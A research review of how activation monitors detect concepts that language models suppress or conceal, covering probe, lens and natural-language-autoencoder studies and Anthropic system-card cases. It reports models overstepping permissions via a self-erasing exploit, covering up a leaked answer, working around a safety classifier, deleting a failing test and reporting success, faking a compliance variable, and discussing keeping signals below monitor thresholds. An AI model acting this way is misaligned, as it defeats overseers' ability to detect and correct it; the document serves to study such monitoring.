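To show that a model was holding something back, Goel and colleagues compared features at two answer options, and Shone and Dunlap compared unlearned models with their originals. An activation monitor reads a single run and usually has no such comparison. A simple test of a monitor is to tell the model not to mention or think about something, such as bread, and see whether the monitor still detects "bread". Two studies from 2026 did this and seem to disagree, with one finding that the forbidden concept stays easy to detect and the other that monitors mostly miss it.

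### A test that looks in one direction

Many monitors are linear. Researchers choose a direction c that stands for a concept, scale it to length 1, and project an activation r onto it:

score = r · c

The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, developers run the model on inputs unrelated to the concept and pick a value that only a small share of the scores, such as 1%, exceed. That share is the false-alarm rate. The test is one-sided, because a low score never triggers an alarm.

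Suppose that the scores on unrelated inputs follow a normal distribution, and that holding the concept in mind shifts this distribution by d standard deviations without changing its spread. Only 1% of the unrelated inputs score more than 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so

detection rate = Φ(d − 2.33)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A two-sided test also raises an alarm for unusually low scores. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, it can allow only 0.5% at each end, so its thresholds are at +2.58 and −2.58.

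| Average score relative to baseline (standard deviations) | One-sided test | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 95% | 92% |
| +1.5 | 20% | 14% |
| +0.7 | 5% | 3% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| −1.5 | under 0.01% | 14% |
| −4 | almost never | 92% |

If suppression leaves the score above the baseline, the one-sided test detects some cases, and more than the two-sided test does. If suppression returns the score exactly to the baseline, both tests raise an alarm only as often as they would for an unrelated input, and moving the threshold doesn't help. If suppression pushes the score below the baseline, only the two-sided test can detect it.

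Weak residues are also the first signals a monitor misses when developers lower its false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the one-sided test still detects 82% of signals at +4, but only 6% of those at +1.5.

### White bears in the prompt

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported that people who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" alone, with an instruction to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. They covered 17 categories of concept, including weapons, self-harm and fraud. When analyzing suppression, they discarded any output that named the forbidden concept.

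Linear probes were trained to distinguish sentences that express a concept from similar sentences that don't. Their AUC (area under the curve) averaged 0.90 to 0.92 in Llama, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random example with the concept than to a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

Those figures measure how well the probes recognize a concept in labeled examples, not how often they detect one that the model is suppressing. A probe with a high AUC can also have a modest detection rate. For the normal distributions above, an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a signal at +1.8, which a one-sided test with a 1% false alarm rate detects only 30% of the time.

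The evidence about suppression comes from the scores that the probes gave to the prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each way of reading the Llama activations, the table shows the layer where forbidding the concept made the largest difference:

| Tokens the probe read | Layer | Concept absent | "Do not mention" | "Include" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens associated with the concept | 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
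| Average of all tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Last token | 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Forbidding a concept clearly raises its score compared with leaving it out of the prompt. But an instruction not to mention a white bear contains the words "white bear". Since no remaining output under suppression named the concept, the name can only have come from the prompt. On the tokens associated with the concept, the score was already 0.80 at layer 0, before any attention head or MLP layer had acted, and it was the same whether the instruction was to include or avoid the concept. At layer 0, the probe is detecting words in the prompt, which an ordinary text search would also find.

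Ramnauth and Scassellati tried to rule this out with instructions that described the concept without naming it, such as one about a large white mammal in arctic regions. In Llama, the average score was 0.55 with these instructions, 0.14 when the concept was absent and 0.77 when the prompt asked for it. The order was the same in the other two models. However, the descriptions use closely related words, and in Mistral the difference was largest at layer 0, so some of the effect must still come from the wording.

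The last token better shows what the model carries forward. There, the effect of forbidding the concept peaked in the first few layers and faded in deeper ones, while a concept the model was supposed to include remained detectable.

The forbidden concept also had only a slight influence on the output. Outputs scored 0.285 for similarity in meaning when the model had to avoid the concept and 0.273 when the prompt left it out. The score was higher, at 0.297, when the model had to avoid something unrelated, such as flowers, perhaps partly because 12% of those outputs named the concept. These scores are weak evidence that a suppressed concept leaks into the text. Ramnauth and Scassellati leave open whether the information their probes recovered plays any causal role.

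### Reading only what the model writes

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoids part of this problem by having a Claude model copy a sentence while following an instruction to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The written text is the same in both cases, so any difference in the activations on that text comes from how the model responds to the instruction.

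Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) turned this task into a benchmark in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* and ran it on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They used 50 sentences and ten everyday concepts, such as bread, milk and deserts. To find the direction for "bread", they recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 99 unrelated words. They then projected the stream at each copied token onto that direction. For comparison, each model copied the same sentences without any mention of bread.

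Telling a model to think about a concept raised the score by more than 5 standard deviations in 20 of the 25 models, at the layer where the effect was greatest. Telling a model not to think about the concept left the score close to the baseline in 24 models. At the layer where suppression was strongest, their averages ranged from 0.35 above the baseline to 0.56 below it. Gemma 4 31B was the exception, at 1.45 below.

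A two-sided test would therefore add little. If the scores were normally distributed, it would detect the shift of −0.56 about 2% of the time and the one in Gemma 4 31B about 13% of the time.

Kowalski and colleagues also tested four kinds of monitor, all of which read only the copied sentence. They used linear probes; the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say; activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations; and a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

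| Monitor | Told to think about the concept | Told not to think about it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, nine models | Nearly always detected, except in the two newest architectures | Detected in 5–21% of trials |
| Jacobian lens, 13 models | Among the top ten words in 76–99% of trials in nine models | Under 10% in 11 models |
| Activation oracles | Confidence rises | Confidence at or near the baseline |
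| Natural language autoencoder, Gemma 3 27B | Concept named in 32% of trials | 0 of 500 trials |

The probes' threshold allowed 1% false alarms, so a detection rate of 5 to 21% is well above chance. It corresponds to a signal of about 0.7 to 1.5 standard deviations on the normal scale. Some trace of the concept remains, mainly on punctuation and words such as "the", but it is too weak to detect reliably in a single trial.

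The autoencoder missed the concept in about two-thirds of trials even when the model was supposed to be thinking about it, so its failure to detect a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. For GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, two open models from OpenAI, an instruction to think about a concept raised scores by less than one standard deviation, so a monitor's failure to detect a concept in these models also provides little evidence about suppression.

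The two studies largely agree once we account for which tokens they used. The white bear probes detected the forbidden concept in the tokens of prompts that named or described it. The benchmark's monitors ran only on unrelated text that the model wrote afterward, where the signal was faint. The studies also report different quantities. A large rise in the average probe score over the baseline doesn't show how many individual cases would cross a strict threshold.

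This difference matters for detecting concealment. A monitor that reads the whole conversation would raise an alarm at the words "do not think about bread", regardless of what the model did next. If a model withheld something without being told to, the monitor would have no such instruction to detect and would depend on any signal that remained elsewhere.

### Control over a signal

The benchmark combines six measures into a score from 0 to 1. The measures test whether a model can raise a concept's signal, push it below the baseline, set it to four levels of intensity, place it in a given part of the sentence, maintain it across different types of word, and confine it to one layer. No model could confine the signal to one layer, and suppression below the baseline was weak almost everywhere, so the overall score mostly reflects control over a raised signal.

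The scores ranged from 0.06 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models. Within most families, newer models scored lower. Early in the training of two Olmo 3 models, the scores were between 0.09 and 0.23. They later rose to about 0.4, although no stage of training explicitly rewarded this ability.

Kowalski and colleagues point out that a model that can control a signal's intensity could in principle keep it just below a monitor's fixed alarm threshold. In 11 of the 25 models, the correlation between the requested level and the ranking of the scores was at least 0.9. On the normal scale, a one-sided test would miss a signal at +2 in 63% of cases. They did not test whether a model can aim for a threshold, which would first require knowing or estimating it.

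### Whether a score is at the baseline depends on how one measures it

Lindsey found that most of the Claude models tested still represented the forbidden word above the baseline. This seems to conflict with the benchmark, but the two studies calculated their scores differently. Lindsey used cosine similarity, which depends only on the direction of the residual stream. Kowalski and colleagues used the projection, which also depends on its length:

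projection = length of the stream × cosine similarity

When Gemma 3 27B was told not to think about a concept, the cosine similarity in later layers stayed above the baseline, but the residual stream became shorter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stream has a length of 100 and a cosine similarity of 0.020 with the vector for "bread" when nobody mentions bread, and that the instruction changes these to 80 and 0.025. The projection, which is the length times the cosine similarity, is 2 in both cases. A monitor that uses the projection would register no change, while one that uses the cosine similarity would register a 25% increase.

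The baselines also differed. Lindsey compared the forbidden word with other words that the prompt didn't mention, while Kowalski and colleagues compared it with the same word in a run without the instruction.

What a monitor detects also depends on which layer it reads. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, even a word the model was supposed to think about faded to the baseline by the final layer. In the older Claude 3 models, it remained above the baseline there. A monitor that read only the final layer could miss a concept that was strongly active in earlier layers, whether or not the model was trying to suppress it.

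### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens often gives meaningless results in the first half of a network, where the directions that stand for words differ from those in the last layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens to correct for this. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change to the residual stream at one token would change the final-layer stream at that token and all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J per layer. If h is the stream at that layer and U the unembedding matrix, the lens calculates

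word scores = softmax(U · norm(J · h))

where norm is the model's final normalization. Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, gives the logit lens. Because of the averaging, the lens shows which words an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens at middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, so the model uses what the lens reads in this case. The basic lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it shows "blackmail" as the fragment "black".

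Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the lens to Claude models of several sizes while the models copied sentences. The target concept almost never appeared when it wasn't mentioned. Simply mentioning it made it appear on most trials, and telling the models not to think about it left the rate roughly the same. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task reduced the rate to well below that for a simple mention. The wording of an instruction therefore affects how much signal is left to detect.

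In a further test with 40 concepts, the forbidden concept reached the top five words in the lens at some point in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. None of these words appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model registers its failure to suppress the thought, but they have not shown that this failure, rather than the instruction to suppress it, causes the words to appear.

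The lens detected forbidden concepts reliably in Claude but rarely in most of the open models. One possible reason is that the studies counted detections differently. For Claude, a detection counted if the concept ranked highly at any copied token in any of the layers searched. For the open models, Kowalski and colleagues checked only the layer where each concept responded most.

Checking more tokens makes a weak signal easier to find. If a concept had an independent 5% chance of appearing at each of 15 tokens, it would appear at least once in 54% of trials. A false-alarm rate of 1% per token would likewise become 14% per trial. False alarms can't explain the results for Claude, where concepts almost never appeared unless they were mentioned. But the models and the wording of the instructions also differed, and no study discussed here separates these explanations.

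### When a silent monitor has missed something

A model doesn't need the concept of bread to copy a sentence about an old photograph. If it perfectly followed an instruction not to think about bread, its activations on the copied text would be the same as if nobody had mentioned bread, and a low monitor score would be correct. The monitor fails only if the score stays low while the concept influences the model's behavior. Kowalski and colleagues describe the models as hiding a concept from monitors, but their experiment doesn't test whether the concept still affects anything the models do.

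Interventions can help settle this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. When they ablated the lens direction for "France" in the earlier layers where the lens gives clear readings, the model could still name France. But when asked for a different country, it gave the implied answer about five times as often as without the ablation. Ablating a different concept of the same kind had a smaller effect.

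In this case, avoiding a word depends on an active representation of it. A monitor that read the right layers could detect that representation, even though the model never outputs the word. Ablating the same direction in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction, so the direction's role changes with depth.

A signal can also be present without affecting the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Replacing the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" made the model identify the language as French, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. An alarm for "Spanish" during the continuation would correctly indicate that the concept was present, but that signal was not what kept the model writing in Spanish.

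In the opposite case, the lens misses information the model is using. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of the width. Yet the lens showed no numbers, and replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the width, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

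Information about the width guided the model's behavior as it continued the text, but in a form that this lens doesn't detect. Nothing suggests that the model was suppressing it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that the lens might likewise miss a harmful behavior that training had made routine. Another monitor might still detect such information. In a separate experiment, past-tense text raised the output of a linear probe for tense by six standard deviations, while the word "past" still ranked low in the lens's list.

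### Longer texts and concepts that the model needs

Suppression may be easy when a model is copying one short, neutral sentence. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) varied the text that followed an instruction not to mention a concept. The forbidden concept rebounded immediately after the instruction, and it rebounded more when the text was longer or related in meaning to the concept. Repetitive text helped the models suppress it. Early layers suppressed the forbidden words, but a few attention heads in middle layers amplified them. A monitor might therefore detect more in a long conversation about a related subject than in the copying task.

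Harder tasks could also weaken control. Kowalski and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B solve increasingly difficult algebra problems, on which its accuracy fell from 96% to 11%. The model could still raise a concept's signal on request, though slightly less well, and that decline may have been due to chance. They did not test whether it could also hold a concept back while solving the problems.

The concepts in the benchmark are simple and harmless. A concept such as deception may be spread over more directions, which could make it harder for a model to suppress and harder for a single probe to detect. The monitors were not specially prepared for evasive models, and the models had no known training in evasion. Other research suggests that such training can make monitors less reliable. Anyone reading the prompts would also have seen that the user had asked the model to hold the concept back.

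A model that concealed a plan would have to keep using information about the plan, for example to keep a false account consistent. None of these experiments requires a model to use a concept while keeping its internal signal low. In the copying task, the model can drop the forbidden concept without affecting the copying. In the test with the implied country, the model needs the concept but has no reason to keep the signal low.

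## Signs of concealment found inside frontier models

In the copying tests, researchers told models what to hold back. Concealment that a model starts on its own is harder to study because researchers don't know in advance where to look. The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which examines its models' activations before release. It has described several cases where an early version of a Claude model hid something from a user or seemed to try to fool a checker. In some, features labeled as concealment, strategic manipulation or avoiding suspicion were active while the model was hiding something.

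### Two cover-ups

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. Its *System Card* (2026) describes two cover-ups, both from internal sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic calls such cases rare and has not seen this behavior in the final version.

In one session, the model needed to edit files it didn't have permission to edit. After a long search, it found a way to insert code into a configuration file that would run with privileges it wasn't supposed to have. It called this approach "sneaky". It also designed the code to disable itself after running, and a comment in the code gave the harmless explanation that this would keep later file comparisons clean. But features for strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the cleanup commands, and a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as it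 wrote the line that triggered the exploit.

In the other session, the user had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model didn't disclose this. It submitted the leaked value and widened the confidence interval around it, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The active features changed along the way:

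| What the model did | Notable active features |
|---|---|
| Wrote the search that was too broad | None of concern |
| Saw the answer | Cheating, having privileged information, "point of no return" |
| Reasoned that it had not meant to see the answer | Rationalizing theft, "just following orders" |
| Widened the confidence interval | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

To choose an interval that wouldn't attract attention, the model had to use the leaked value it was hiding and some idea of how precise an honest estimate would be. The best reason to expect active signs of concealment is that a model has to use the hidden information to disguise it.

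In both sessions, however, the model's wording ("sneaky", "not implausibly tight") was grounds for suspicion even without looking at activations. A third session shows more clearly what activations can add. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed with the decision, then left a place in the script for the flag and wrote a comment telling the user to add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the comment, although the text mentioned none of these.

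Those features don't establish bad intent. Anthropic also used a tool that describes activations in words, and its descriptions suggest that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong.

### How Anthropic chose the features

The features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through an early version of the model. Anthropic began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behavior, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated process generated contrasting pairs of examples for each concept, and the researchers used these pairs to find matching features. They added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts. To show what a feature stands for, they display the texts that activate it most strongly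 and the tokens whose logits it changes most.

During training, the researchers regularly sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it, and they reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups by hand.

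The filtering was necessary partly because false alarms add up across features, as they do across tokens. It also deals with a weakness of the labels, since a feature for deception may be active whenever the text is about deception. But filtering can't find a transcript that never triggered an alarm. The test is one-sided, like the monitors in the copying experiments, so it misses features with unusually low activation.

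Even so, the process found behavior that might otherwise have been hard to spot. In one training episode, it flagged the model because a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored. The model found files that specified the grading criteria.

### What steering showed

A feature that is active during a cover-up may not help cause it. Anthropic used steering to test whether features caused behavior, but it reports no such test on the two cover-ups. Its clearest experiment used a session in which the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change. The model searched for them in places it should not have looked, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running process. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

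Subtracting this feature made the model search for credentials less often and pursue the task by ordinary means. Adding it also reduced the searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount made misconduct more likely, and only a larger amount led to refusal.

Anthropic suggests that such features represent both a forbidden action and its bad connotations. A weak activation may lead the model to consider the action, while a strong one triggers a refusal that competes with it. If so, activation strength is a poor predictor of what the model will do next, because the strongest activation might come just before a refusal. The experiment only approximates normal runs, since steering added the same vector at every token, whereas the feature is normally active at particular points.

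No one has run even this test on the "avoiding suspicion" features. Suppressing them might have led the model to report the leak, led it to submit the exact value with a suspiciously narrow interval, or changed nothing.

To investigate where the behavior came from, Anthropic also cut off transcripts just before various kinds of misconduct and let two versions of the model continue them. The fully trained version deceived or concealed somewhat less often than the version that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. Later training therefore doesn't seem to have created this tendency, although the transcripts may have contained cues that encouraged the earlier version to misbehave.

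### Search results left out of a summary

A model can also conceal something by leaving it out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes two such cases in early versions of that model. In both, another AI system acting as an automated auditor played the user and made up the results of the model's actions.

In one case, the model was told in its instructions that the user would not see its search results. When the user asked what it was most curious about, the model searched for news about interpretability research. The auditor supplied fake articles reporting that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model replied that the field was making interesting progress. It based this on what it already knew and didn't mention the articles.

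Anthropic examined this transcript with a sparse autoencoder of about 3 million features. A feature related to prompt injection, the planting of text in a model's input to manipulate it, was active on the fake articles. A feature for ignoring prompt injections became active before the reply and stayed active during it. A feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active, and one for "fake explanations" became active as the reply went on.

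Anthropic infers that the model recognized the articles as planted and represented its silence as concealment. The likely cause is training that teaches the model to ignore suspicious tool results. The researchers found the same pattern several times in a random sample of training transcripts. In one transcript, the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters, and the feature for holding back its thoughts was active again.

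The case counts as concealment because the reply kept the user from learning about the articles, even if a trained habit explains it. It also suggests that an omission can leave an active sign, although here the model also wrote a misleading summary in place of the results. The auditor's other case is closer to a pure omission. Because of a formatting error, the model saw two versions of a file, one with harmless advice and one with instructions for escaping containment and avoiding retraining. It told the user only about the harmless version. Anthropic describes feature activations for the search results but not for the file.

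The researchers checked their interpretation of the features by asking the model to continue each transcript in another voice. In 12 of 30 analyses of the exchange about the search results, the model noted that the reply could seem uncooperative or deceptive. None of its analyses of the exchange about the file raised the issue, but when it wrote the user's next message, 5 of 10 simulated users were noticeably concerned. The model can evidently recognize both omissions as questionable. This doesn't show that it recognized them while writing the original replies, because it could have drawn new conclusions later from the whole transcript.

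Anthropic labeled another feature in the same autoencoder "fraud/deception". Its strongest examples involved scams, often with someone assuming a false identity, but it was also active when a user asked the model to play a human character in a harmless customer service exercise. The feature might simply represent pretending to be someone else, which scams and role-play have in common, though Anthropic can't rule out that the model regarded the role as deceptive. If the feature does represent pretending, an alarm based on it would also flag harmless role-play as fraud.

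### Turning activations into text and back

A sparse autoencoder can report only concepts for which it has learned a feature. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in free text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several Claude models from two modified copies of the model under study:

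1. The verbalizer receives the residual stream vector for one token at one layer and writes a description of it, less than 500 tokens long.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

If h is the original vector and ĥ the reconstruction, the verbalizer's reward is

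reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

where ‖h − ĥ‖ is the distance between the two vectors. Nothing in this formula requires the description to be readable or true. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. At that stage, the reconstructions accounted for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to 60 to 80%.

The descriptions therefore miss between a fifth and two-fifths of the variance. The reward barely penalizes the verbalizer for omitting a faint signal, because the omission hardly affects the distance. This may help explain why the NLA for Gemma 3 27B never named a concept that the model had to avoid thinking about.

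The descriptions also contain invented claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details, and that claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because nobody can check claims about what the model is thinking in the same way.

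An intervention gives indirect support. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's stream at one token. This made the model give odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. The description had apparently captured something that influenced the answer.

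Anthropic used an earlier verbalizer of this kind on Mythos Preview. In one training episode, the task prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway and set an unused variable called No_macro_used to "True". Its written output contained no reasoning about a grader, but the verbalizer described the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

In another episode, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions of about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader. A sparse feature for self-aware rule breaking was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no active feature for awareness of a grader. It suspects the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned one. A monitor limited to those features could have detected the rule breaking but not the thoughts about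 grading, even if the model was not trying to suppress them. Anthropic did not test whether these thoughts affected the model's actions in either episode.

### Evaluation awareness that a model does not voice

Developers test models in staged situations, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was going to replace it and was having an affair. The model decided against blackmail. Its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

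Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this more widely by applying the NLA to 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, it never voiced that awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports 16% on a test that gave the model a chance to take destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. In real conversations on Claude's website, the figure was below 1%.

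Since nobody can observe a model's actual belief, the researchers tested whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed:

| Comparison | Expected awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real use instead of evaluations | Lower | Low but not zero |
| Steering toward the idea of being tested | Higher | Higher on all six evaluations |
| Steering away from it | Lower | Lower on all six |
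| Rewriting prompts to look more realistic | Lower | Lower or equal on all 11, with several differences within noise |

These results are good evidence that the measure tracks evaluation awareness. They don't establish how common evaluation awareness is, because the percentage depends on how many tokens are checked. The method also produced false positives. It flagged two of 50 internal Claude Code sessions, and in both the user was discussing how to design evaluations.

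On the blackmail test, the NLA found awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it openly. One reason is that a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response thousands of tokens long. But even at tokens right next to such a remark, the NLA's descriptions did not express awareness. If an NLA can miss a suspicion the model has just stated, a description that mentions no suspicion is weak evidence that the model has none.

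A model that doesn't mention its awareness of being tested isn't always concealing it, either. Models represent many things they have no reason to mention, and in most of these tests nobody asked whether the situation seemed real.

The results for Mythos Preview were similar. In its behavioral tests, 7.6% of the model's turns showed test awareness, usually unvoiced, and a further 9.4% were ambiguous. In internal Claude Code sessions, the model showed test awareness in about 0.3% of turns. A linear probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. When Anthropic subtracted directions related to test awareness in an early version, the model became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse, so the awareness had been making it more careful. The effects on deception and power-seeking were limited.

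A model can also behave differently when a task looks like a test, even if its reasoning doesn't mention being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often when a task looked like an evaluation. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable reference to being tested. The models still added type hints more often in test-like tasks than in ordinary ones, with a gap of 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one.

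### Monitoring at the end of 2026

Newer models make this problem more urgent. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning internally, their text will probably reveal less of it.

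Anthropic's interpretability team has turned to research that can help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations directly. Lindsey cites models' attempts to cover up disallowed actions as one reason for the change. The team says it still needs to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Mythos 5, judges it very unlikely that the model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report lists limits of this assessment, including the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes and that models are better at acting covertly than it believes.

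NLAs also require a lot of compute, because an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes. At 300 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for long transcripts and for large-scale monitoring during training. Sparse features and linear probes need much less compute, but someone has to choose in advance which of them to watch.

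Comparable evidence from other developers is scarce. OpenAI's finding concerns written reasoning, not activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a shift toward directly useful work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team member Neel Nanda cites steering a model not to think it is being tested as an example of a useful technique. Neither source describes features active during a real cover-up. That evidence comes from one company, which used its own tools on its own models and chose which cases to publish.

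### Which cases come to light

Whether researchers find a case of concealment depends on what it leaves behind:

| | Misconduct visible in the transcript | Misconduct not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored features strongly active | A reader or a monitor can find it | Only a monitor can find it |
| Monitored features quiet | Only a reader can find it | Neither can find it |

Discovered cases can't show how many cases belong in the bottom right cell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model hides something in 1,000 sessions and the monitored features are strongly active in 50 of them. If researchers can find such sessions only through the monitor, every case they examine will have strongly active features, even though this is true of only 5% of the sessions in which the model hides something.

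The two cover-ups may have a version of this problem. Anthropic describes them as cases in which the model did something wrong, represented it internally as a rule violation, and then obscured it. A cover-up without that internal representation would not fit the description, so the agreement between cover-ups and active features is partly a result of how the cases were defined.

The argument that hiding something takes computation is convincing for an elaborate disguise, such as the widened confidence interval, but less convincing for an omission. A model can leave a deleted file out of a report just by writing one sentence fewer, and it may never represent the omission as a decision. Even when the computation is present, it can involve features whose labels nobody associates with deception. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers under harm pressure, for instance, the features behind those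 answers represented refusal and harm.

On the other hand, models from early 2026 were not very good at keeping secrets in what they wrote. Anthropic gave several Claude models a password, told them never to reveal it even in their reasoning, and had an automated investigator question them. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the password secret best, but no model was particularly reliable over a long conversation. Such models would presumably have left visible traces in many attempts at concealment, so it is less likely that many attempts stayed perfectly hidden. However, a model could pass this test while its activations still represented the password, and a model that failed might still keep other secrets.

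A better check is to train a model to keep a secret and count how often investigators miss it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an AI auditor on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in a reward model, which scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The hidden aim produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and the auditor had to discover the aim behind them. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with only other tools.

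The NLA clearly helped, but the auditor still failed in more than four-fifths of its attempts. Those failures don't show that the information was missing from the model's activations. The NLA's descriptions sometimes referred directly to the invented study from which the model had learned about the errors, so some of the failures may be the auditor's. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained just before the middle of the network detected references to reward models. One trained two-thirds of the way through described individual habits but not the aim that connected them. Sparse features from the same layer as the more successful NLA also described the habits without the aim.

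## Tests that look for a missing or suppressed signal

Most of Anthropic's evidence about concealment began with features that were unusually active. An auditor can also look for a signal that should be present but isn't, or for an ability that returns when something disturbs the model. Both approaches need a baseline, because nearly every feature is inactive on any given token.

### What an absence is worth

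Let p be the share of similar contexts in which a feature is active. Finding the feature inactive then provides

information = −log₂(1 − p)

in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If the feature is active in 98% of matched contexts, its absence carries about 5.6 bits. If it is active in 1% of them, its absence carries about 0.01 bits. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, where about a hundred of 30 million features are active at each token, the absence of a typical feature carries about five millionths of a bit.

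A feature that is active in a fraction p of contexts provides −log₂(p) bits when it appears, or 6.6 bits if p is 1%. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) similarly ranks sparse features by multiplying each feature's average activation by the logarithm of 1 divided by its usual frequency. This score favors rare features that are active, but it is always zero for an inactive feature, however surprising its absence. A two-sided threshold can flag low values, but the auditor still has to know what is normal in that context.

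A feature may also be unexpectedly inactive for reasons other than suppression. Suppose a model suppresses the feature's concept in 100 of 100,000 runs, and the feature is inactive in 90 of those. If it is also inactive in 2% of the other 99,900 runs, a test that treats inactivity as a sign of suppression would raise 1,998 false alarms, and only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

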